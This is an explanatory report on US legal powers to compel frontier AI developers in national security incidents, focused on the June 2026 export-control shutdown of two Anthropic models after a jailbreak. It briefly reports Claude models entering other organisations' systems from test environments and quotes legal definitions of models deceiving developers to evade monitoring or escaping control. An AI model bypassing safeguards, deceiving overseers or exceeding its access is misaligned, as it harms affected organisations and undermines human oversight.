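# Government powers to direct private frontier AI developers in a national security incident

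## What a government may need from an AI developer, and why it needs a law to demand it

A handful of private companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers sell the use of their models to the public, businesses and governments, and mostly decide for themselves what to build, whom to serve and how to protect their models. That arrangement is harder to maintain in a national security incident, meaning an event in which an AI system's capability, theft, misuse or behaviour threatens the security of the state. Officials responding to an incident will usually find that a private company holds the model and the records of its use, and employs the people who understand it.

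A government can ask an AI company for help, and will often get it. If the company refuses, the government needs a legal power to compel it, and few of the available laws were written with AI in mind. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline for 18 days. A Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal described the order as the most significant incursion officials had ever made into an AI company's operations.

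### What the developer controls

A frontier developer's most valuable asset is the file containing its model's weights, the numbers the model acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they own or rent, and sell remote access. Customers send requests over the internet and get back answers without receiving the weights.

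A developer can cut off remote access for one customer, or for everyone, within hours, but nobody can do that once others have copies of the weights. An article in Lawfare pointed out that after the developer of an open model publishes its weights for anyone to download, policymakers may have no way to fix a mistake. The difference between using a model remotely and having its weights also matters in law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, observed that an export control on weights alone would not cover ordinary users of a remote service, who never receive the weights, but would cover the developer's own foreign employees.

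An official would next ask about computing power, which Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, counts with data and algorithms as one of the three components of AI. Developers often rent it. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so an official who wants a model switched off may be able to approach the supplier as well as the developer.

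A government may also need the developer's staff, who would be the hardest to replace. An agency that seized every server would still need people who can retrain the model, read its logs and judge whether a repair has worked. Many of those people are foreign nationals, and Rozenshtein warned that a control on model weights could lock out "some of the very researchers needed to fix the problems".

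### Four kinds of incident

The June 2026 order followed the discovery of a dangerous capability in Anthropic's newly released Fable 5. Someone had found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. The government's side and Anthropic disagree about how serious it was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, spoke for the government's side and said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said it exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. In an incident of this kind, officials may well have to act while the facts are in dispute and the company has most of the evidence.

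Theft of the weights is a different problem because the developer cannot shut down the stolen copy. The government then needs to know what the thieves took and how, and it will want the remaining copies better guarded. In June 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked administration officials to consider how to protect weights from China and other adversaries. Just Security discussed reports from earlier that year that unauthorised users had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. That is less serious than theft, because a company can revoke access to a model it runs.

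A system may also act outside its limits without a thief or malicious customer being involved, for instance by breaking into computers that nobody told it to access. Banks's letter also mentioned this worry, citing experts on how hard it is to keep systems that automate AI research under human control. The developer may be the only party able to tell what the system did and whether other copies are likely to do the same.

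Finally, the state may need the developer's help against an attack from somewhere else. A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders patch them before an intruder exploits them. The White House had already arranged for agencies to use Mythos and similar models on their own systems. In an emergency, the government might want that help immediately, ahead of paying customers, and possibly for purposes the developer's terms forbid.

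### Five demands

What officials might require in these incidents comes down to five verbs: inform, stop, supply, change and hand over.

A government may demand information from a developer, such as test results, security reports, records of use or news of an attack. It may order the developer to stop something, by withdrawing a model, blocking a class of users or halting a training run. It may require the developer to supply it with a model or computing capacity, perhaps before other customers. It may also demand changes to the product or to the way the company protects it, such as tighter security around the weights. It may want a model's restrictions tightened or loosened. In June 2026, according to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to repair Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model. Four months earlier, the Pentagon had wanted fewer restrictions from Anthropic, which would not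 allow the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Finally, a government may demand that the developer hand over the weights, the facilities or the business itself.

The boundaries between these kinds of demand are unclear, and *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) shows how much can depend on the one between supply and change. If the Pentagon asks for Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits on its use, the government can argue that it wants the same model on different terms, which is supply. Anthropic can argue that the limits are part of the service and that it sells Claude to nobody without them, so the government is demanding a new product. If the Pentagon asks Anthropic to retrain the model without its safeguards, the demand looks much more like change.

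### Requests, contract conditions and binding orders

Officials can put any of these demands to a company in three legal forms. One is a request, which the company can decline without breaking the law. In late June 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be available to only a small set of US companies, at the government's request.

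A contract condition binds a company because the company agreed to it, so a supplier that dislikes a new condition can refuse it and lose the business. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, the department's AI contracts include a standard clause permitting "any lawful use". Anthropic's existing contract contained the company's own conditions, which the Pentagon had accepted.

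A binding order applies whether or not the company agrees, carries a penalty for disobedience, and must rest on a law. The export-control letter to Anthropic was such an order. The government says it sent the letter after a request had failed.

That sequence explains why the line between asking and ordering is less firm than it looks. Early in June 2026 President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that set up voluntary testing of frontier models. As Just Security pointed out, section 3(c) provides that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Within a fortnight the Commerce Department had shut down two models. This did not contradict the clause, which limits what officials can do under that executive order and leaves the export-control statutes as they were. But a developer that receives a request now knows that export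 controls may follow. The Center for American Progress called the resulting system "voluntary" in name only. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, gave that reading some support in October, when he vowed in an interview with The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate With Government*, to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate. The administration had still not published its framework when Conner (2026) wrote about it on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, so outsiders could not easily check how voluntary the system was.

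### Standing powers and emergency powers

Officials can use some laws without first declaring an emergency. Under export controls, for example, the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. The Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law under which the president can direct private industry for national defence, also applies in peacetime. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, President George H. W. Bush objected in 1992 to using the DPA to collect industrial data from companies in peacetime, because he saw it as an intrusion on the people who own and work in them.

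Other powers require a presidential declaration first. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can regulate dealings with foreign interests only after declaring a national emergency. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 likewise requires a presidential proclamation. Because the president makes the declaration, this requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, but it forces the White House to state publicly what the emergency is.

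Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* explains, and those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025. The latest extension runs only to December 11, 2026, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. If an incident occurred during a lapse, officials would not have the powers they had planned to use.

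### Why the president needs a law: the steel seizure of 1952

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws and the president "the executive Power". The scope of the executive power has been disputed since 1793, when Alexander Hamilton read it as a broad grant with stated exceptions and James Madison replied that under such a reading no citizen could know what kind of government they lived under. The leading authority on orders to private companies is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which arose from a wartime labour dispute. The fullest account here is the Constitution Annotated, an official commentary published by the Government Publishing Office (GPO 2022).

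In April 1952 the United States was fighting in Korea and its steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman believed a stoppage would endanger national defence. On 8 April he ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize the steel mills and run them. The order cited no particular statute, only the president's general powers under the Constitution and laws. Truman reported the seizure to Congress and conceded that Congress could override it, but Congress took no action.

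The steel companies sued. In the district court a government lawyer, Holmes Baldridge, argued that the president had acted on inherent executive power and that judges could not control its use in an emergency, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The judge blocked the seizure. An appeals court put that ruling on hold, and the Supreme Court took the case before the appeal was decided. It ruled on 2 June, according to Annenberg Classroom, less than eight weeks after Truman's order. That was fast for a court, but the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models would have ended well before a ruling that took as long.

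The justices held by six votes to three that the seizure was unconstitutional. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, found no statute that authorised it, expressly or by implication. Congress had refused to give the president power to seize plants in labour disputes when it debated the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947. Truman's role as commander in chief did not give him the power either. Taking over the mills was in substance lawmaking, which only Congress can do. Congress could have ordered the seizure, but the president could not do so without its authority, even to prevent what he believed would be a national catastrophe.

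Several justices in the majority were less strict than Black. As Louis Fisher recounts in vLex's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, Harold Burton left open what a president might do if an invasion or attack were imminent, and Tom Clark accepted that the Constitution gives the president extensive authority in a grave national emergency. A government lawyer defending an AI order that no statute authorizes would start with those two opinions.

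Later courts have followed the opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three categories according to what Congress had done about the subject. Each category fits one of the demands on an AI developer.

Where Congress has authorised the act, the president's authority "is at its maximum". For example, section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information needed to administer the Act, and President Biden's administration relied on it to make developers report on training, safety tests and the security of their weights. A company that objected could argue that the Act does not cover such reports, or that no branch of government may demand them, but it could hardly argue that the president had acted without Congress.

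Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, Jackson saw a "zone of twilight" in which the outcome would depend more on events than on theory. A demand to stop could easily fall in this zone. Suppose a president orders a developer to withdraw a model from American customers because it will help anyone attack a hospital. Export controls deal with foreign countries and foreign persons, so they are poorly suited to such an order, and if no other statute applies, the president has only the constitutional powers of the office. Even an order to cut off foreign users might fall in this zone. Rozenshtein noted that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American software over the internet, and that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to it. That bill has passed only one chamber, so it gives the president no authority if existing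 law turns out not to cover such use.

When the president acts against the express or implied will of Congress, presidential power is "at its lowest ebb", and courts can uphold the act only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's reach. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category, and a demand to hand over a model's weights without a statute would probably belong there too. The original DPA included a power to requisition property, which Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let expire in 1953. That power was still in force when Truman seized the mills, but his order did not invoke it. A president's lawyers would argue that letting a law lapse is silence, a weaker signal than Congress's refusal in 1947 to authorize such seizures, so the case belongs in the twilight zone. That argument has some force, but the case would be hard to win because the facts are so close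 to Truman's.

Presidents rarely prevail against Congress even in foreign affairs, where their own powers are strongest. *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), about how passports record a birth in Jerusalem, appears to be the first case in which the Supreme Court let a president disregard a statute in that field. A government lawyer therefore needs to find a statute that fits the demand. Jones Walker, a law firm, expects the *Youngstown* question to matter when the government demands changes to a model. It argues that compelling a company to remove safeguards it considers essential is different from compelling it to sell its product.

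Before the disputes of 2026, the Institute for Law & AI reviewed existing federal laws and concluded that they could not together form a complete system for overseeing frontier AI. More laws might support a single demand. The table lists the main ones in the US, but inclusion means only that a government lawyer could argue that the law authorizes the demand.

| Demand | Example | US laws that might support it |
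|---|---|---|
| Inform | Report test results or a theft of weights | DPA, section 705; conditions in federal contracts and funding |
| Stop | Cut off foreign users, or withdraw a model | Export Control Reform Act and the Export Administration Regulations; IEEPA; Communications Act, section 606(c); DPA, Title I; consumer protection law |
| Supply | Give the government priority use of a model | DPA, Title I (priority orders and allocation) and Title III (purchases and subsidies); federal contracts |
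| Change | Repair, add or remove safeguards; tighten security | DPA, Title I; conditions on export licences; conditions in federal contracts; consumer protection law |
| Hand over | Give up weights, facilities or control of the business | DPA, Title I (allocation); Communications Act, section 606(c); IEEPA and foreign-investment review where a foreign interest is involved |

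## Finding out what has happened: reporting duties, information demands and early access

Officials cannot choose among these demands until they know something has gone wrong, and the developer will usually know first. California requires AI companies to report some incidents, and New York will from January 2027. The federal government has no reporting law aimed at AI, so it depends on general investigative powers and on what developers agree to share.

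### State reporting duties

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A developer of either size must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which might be a police force or a public safety agency. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

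- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

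A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

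These definitions leave out much of what a national security official would want to know. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report it. A newly found jailbreak, like the one that prompted the June 2026 export-control order, is not reportable until it leads to harm. Most break-ins by AI systems are not reportable either. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. SB 53 would require a developer to report such a case only if it injured someone, did damage on a catastrophic scale or involved the kind of deception described above.

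Two other parts of SB 53 could provide an earlier warning. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law also protects employees whose job is to manage these risks. A developer may not forbid them to tell a federal authority about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or punish them for doing so, even if no one has yet been injured. A federal agency might therefore learn of a danger from an employee when the company had no duty to report it.

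New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, including its gaps, but sets a much shorter deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of deciding that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger prevents a company from delaying the report by prolonging its investigation. Large developers must also give the state the names of three contacts, which could save officials time in the first hours of an incident.

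| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
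| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only against large developers. Smaller developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under these provisions. The maximum penalty is small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

Neither law guarantees that the report will reach the federal government. California officials may send it there, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York lets its new office decide. California's 15-day deadline is also long for an emergency, given that the June shutdown lasted 18 days.

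Congress could override both laws. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported in June that a draft House bill would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Both bills are still drafts, so for now developers have to comply with the state rules. If there were an equivalent federal reporting standard, both states would let developers follow it instead, though New York would still require a copy of each report.

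The nearest federal equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The duty depends on a rule that CISA has yet to issue. The rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

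It is also unclear how many AI developers the rule will cover. AI is not its own critical infrastructure sector, although *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report calling for it to become one. A developer might qualify as part of the information technology sector. If so, it might have to report hackers' theft of its weights even if nobody was hurt, which would close one of the gaps in the state laws. The rule would still not require a developer to report discovering that its model can help build a weapon, because that is not a cyber incident.

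### The Defense Production Act's information power

Federal officials who do not want to wait for a report can consider using section 705 of the Defense Production Act, one of the general provisions in Title VII. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". According to Ball and Frazier's *Kicking the Tires* (2026), this power is usually understood to let officials take testimony and inspect a company's books, records and property. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

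President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used this power to require companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government "on an ongoing basis". The initial threshold was 10²⁶ operations, the figure California later adopted. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the Act allows a standing reporting duty.

The government would rely on the broad wording of Section 705, which mentions reports as well as inspections and leaves the president to judge what information is necessary or appropriate. Officials could add that they can hardly plan to use AI for national defence without knowing which models exist and how well their owners protect them.

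The objection is that the information must serve the administration of the Act. Ball and Frazier call Title VII a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials run the Act's main programmes, for example by finding weak points in supply chains. They doubt that the president could use it to force developers to submit models for vetting, because such vetting may have little to do with any particular defence effort. Their argument is persuasive against a demand for the model itself, and it casts some doubt on permanent reporting by every large developer. It is much weaker against a single demand after the theft of a model the armed forces rely on, such as an order to list the stolen files. Even that demand could fail if the Act lapsed again.

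### Subpoenas, search warrants and intelligence orders

If officials suspect a crime, a grand jury can subpoena the developer's existing documents, including security logs, test results and internal messages, and can call employees to testify. Agencies can issue their own subpoenas where a statute allows it. The company can ask a judge to quash an unreasonable subpoena, and the emergency may end before the judge rules. A subpoena for documents does not oblige the company to run a new test on its model.

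A search warrant is quicker and harder to resist. A judge can issue one on probable cause to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a crime, whether or not the company is a suspect. Agents could then copy data from the company's servers, in principle including model weights. Prosecutors also generally get a warrant to read customers' conversations. But there is no basis for a warrant if a developer discovers a dangerous ability in its own model and no one has committed a crime.

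A warrant also does not make engineers explain what the agents have copied. It remains uncertain how much technical help a court can compel. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the government dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone.

Intelligence law deals mainly with communications. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a special court can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent. Since 2008, section 702 has also let the government direct communications providers to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each person. The FBI can use a national security letter to get subscriber details, but not the content of messages, without a judge's approval. If an AI service counts as a communications provider, the government might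 be able to use these powers to find out who was using a model and what a foreign spy had asked it. They are a poor way to get a developer's test results or to find out why a model misbehaved.

### Early access by agreement

The US government relies on agreements with developers to learn what a new model can do before its release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models that companies choose to submit. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind,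 Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

Such tests can give defenders time to prepare. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. Ball and Frazier say this work would take people 20 hours. They proposed that CAISI pass such findings to CISA two or three weeks before a model's general release. If a significant incident seemed imminent, CISA could then draw on a federal response fund to help hospitals, local governments and others protect their systems.

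President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), made the process more formal. It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

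The order says it creates no licensing requirement, so a developer can refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It added that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers. Because the threshold measures only cyber capabilities, a model that was dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology might never meet it. Early access also ends when a model is released, and the order does not require developers to report any jailbreaks or thefts that happen afterwards.

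The framework's secrecy makes it hard to judge how the process has worked since August. The White House said it had finished the framework by its deadline but would not disclose the contents or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August officials went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Only participating companies were to see the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The document was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and in mid-October. Outsiders therefore cannot check which models the NSA has designated, or whether a review has led a developer to delay or repair one. The Next Web argued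 that the secret thresholds and the preview period amount to a de facto gate.

CAISI's findings have also become harder to see. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause publishing its model reviews while the government implemented the order. It also described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models. The order favours the NSA, since it gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role in designing the process.

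Participation has depended partly on persuasion. In June the White House publicly pressed Meta to join a review programme to which OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). On 29 September Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed a White House accord on AI safety. The accord calls for internal controls, a company team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee that receives the results, according to Mascellino. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Its reports go to the company's board, so the government would still depend on the company to report problems to it.

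### Legal protection for sharing threat information

A company willing to share information may still hesitate if its lawyers fear a lawsuit. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that fear by protecting companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other in the ways the Act allows. After a theft of model weights, for example, a developer could share the internet addresses the intruders used and the software flaw they exploited. The protection is less certain for a report that a model has learned to do something dangerous, because that may not count as information about a cyber threat under the Act.

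The Act does not require anyone to share information, but other federal plans depend on it. Executive Order 14409 created a Treasury-led clearinghouse through which AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily help find software flaws and distribute patches. Without the Act's protection from lawsuits, companies would have more reason to clear each disclosure with lawyers first, which could delay defenders by hours or days.

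A stopgap measure keeps the protections in place only until 11 December 2026, when most of the Defense Production Act also expires. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend them through 2035 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The draft House bill that would pre-empt state AI laws would also extend the Act through fiscal year 2035.

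## Ordering a developer to cut off access: the export-control order of June 2026

When officials believe a model is dangerous, their most urgent demand will probably be that the developer cut off access to it. The US government made that demand of Anthropic in June 2026 under export-control laws, which Congress wrote to prevent foreign access to sensitive goods and know-how. The order restricted only foreigners, but it led to every customer, including Americans, losing access to two models. It lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

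### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

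Amazon researchers soon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to federal officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carried Bloomberg's account in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" before it could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Such a licence covers one applicant and the transactions described in its application. "Foreign person" covers nearly everyone who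 is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also shut out Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" but did not explain what the danger was.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The National Security Agency, which had been using the latest Mythos, lost access too, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. President Trump turned down British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption.

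The shutdown was worldwide partly because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. If it had been able to, it could have kept serving Americans, and an American criminal could have kept using the technique that had alarmed the government. An export control leads to a complete shutdown only when the developer cannot tell foreign users from American ones.

### The dispute over the danger

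The government has said little in public about its evidence. David Sacks gave the fullest version of its case. He said Anthropic had refused to repair or withdraw Fable 5 and, in remarks that Rozenshtein quoted, accused it of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

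China may also have been a factor. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentioned an anonymously sourced claim that officials feared a China-linked group would reach Mythos through the bypass. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, even though Amazon's researchers had bypassed only the safeguards on Fable 5.

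Anthropic's first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described a narrow technique that had exposed a few simple, already known software flaws. Government, private and in-house testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. By the end of the month, Anthropic had studied Amazon's report and acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But when the company gave the same problem to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all of them could write such code too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

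These are Anthropic's own tests, but they are specific, and the government has not publicly answered them. They make it hard to believe that the reported findings gave an attacker much that was new. An official could still reasonably worry about a wider bypass. Only the safeguards kept the public from using the full abilities of Mythos 5, someone had found a flaw in them within days, and Anthropic itself expects that people will eventually find universal jailbreaks. But the same worry applies to any powerful model that depends on safeguards, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies.

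Kessler told the committee that CAISI, the department's testing centre, is responsible for assessing models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the Commerce secretary had treated as inadequate, though they may have formed that view only after the order.

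### The two letters that ended it

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the company's co-founder Tom Brown later negotiated with Lutnick in person while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background.

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on Mythos 5. Anthropic could now provide the model to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Semafor reported that the organisations numbered more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

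A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the letter, Lutnick recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic published a longer list, promising officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

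Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens user requests, to catch the technique Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The order to cut off access therefore led to the fix the government says it had originally requested.

The commitments rest on the last paragraph of the June 30 letter, in which Commerce reserves the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change "or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". This arrangement is unusual because Anthropic did not make the commitments as conditions of a licence, and nobody has published a contract. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, objected that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promises no notice, hearing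 or appeal. Although the firm had a side in the dispute, its objection is sound because Anthropic cannot know in advance what would count as a breach.

### How a letter can require a licence overnight

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian products with military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does so through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations apply to "items", meaning physical goods, software or technology. Almost any item in the United States is subject to them, even if it is on no control list, but exporters can send most unlisted items to most countries without a licence.

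Some of the rules depend on who will use an item and for what. Lutnick relied on one of these, section 744.22, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Its general prohibition forbids anyone to export an item without a licence if they know it is meant for a military intelligence use or organisation in certain countries. These include China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, and embargoed states such as Iran.

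Anthropic did not need to know of any such customer for the rule to apply. Under paragraph (b), the Bureau of Industry and Security may tell a company individually that "specific exports" need a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will end up in military-intelligence use in one of those countries. Such a letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect on receipt, without public notice or comment. Kessler told the House committee that the letters also do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Commerce had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

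Lutnick's other authority was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, the part of ECRA on emerging technologies. It requires the Commerce secretary to control technologies that the government has identified as essential to national security. The secretary may use interim controls, such as telling a person that an export needs a licence, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute.

A licence requirement applies only if the company is exporting something. Exporting includes sending an item abroad, but the regulations also cover "deemed exports". If someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. An engineer who learns how to build a sensitive machine in California can take that knowledge home. For an AI company with many foreign researchers, this rule can restrict what it shares with its own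 staff, even inside its US offices.

A wilful breach of an order under ECRA is a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Even if the breach was not wilful, it can bring civil penalties of up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Commerce can also bar the offender from exporting. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so if each foreign user counted as a separate violation, leaving the model on over the weekend could have been ruinous.

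### Weights, running model or answers

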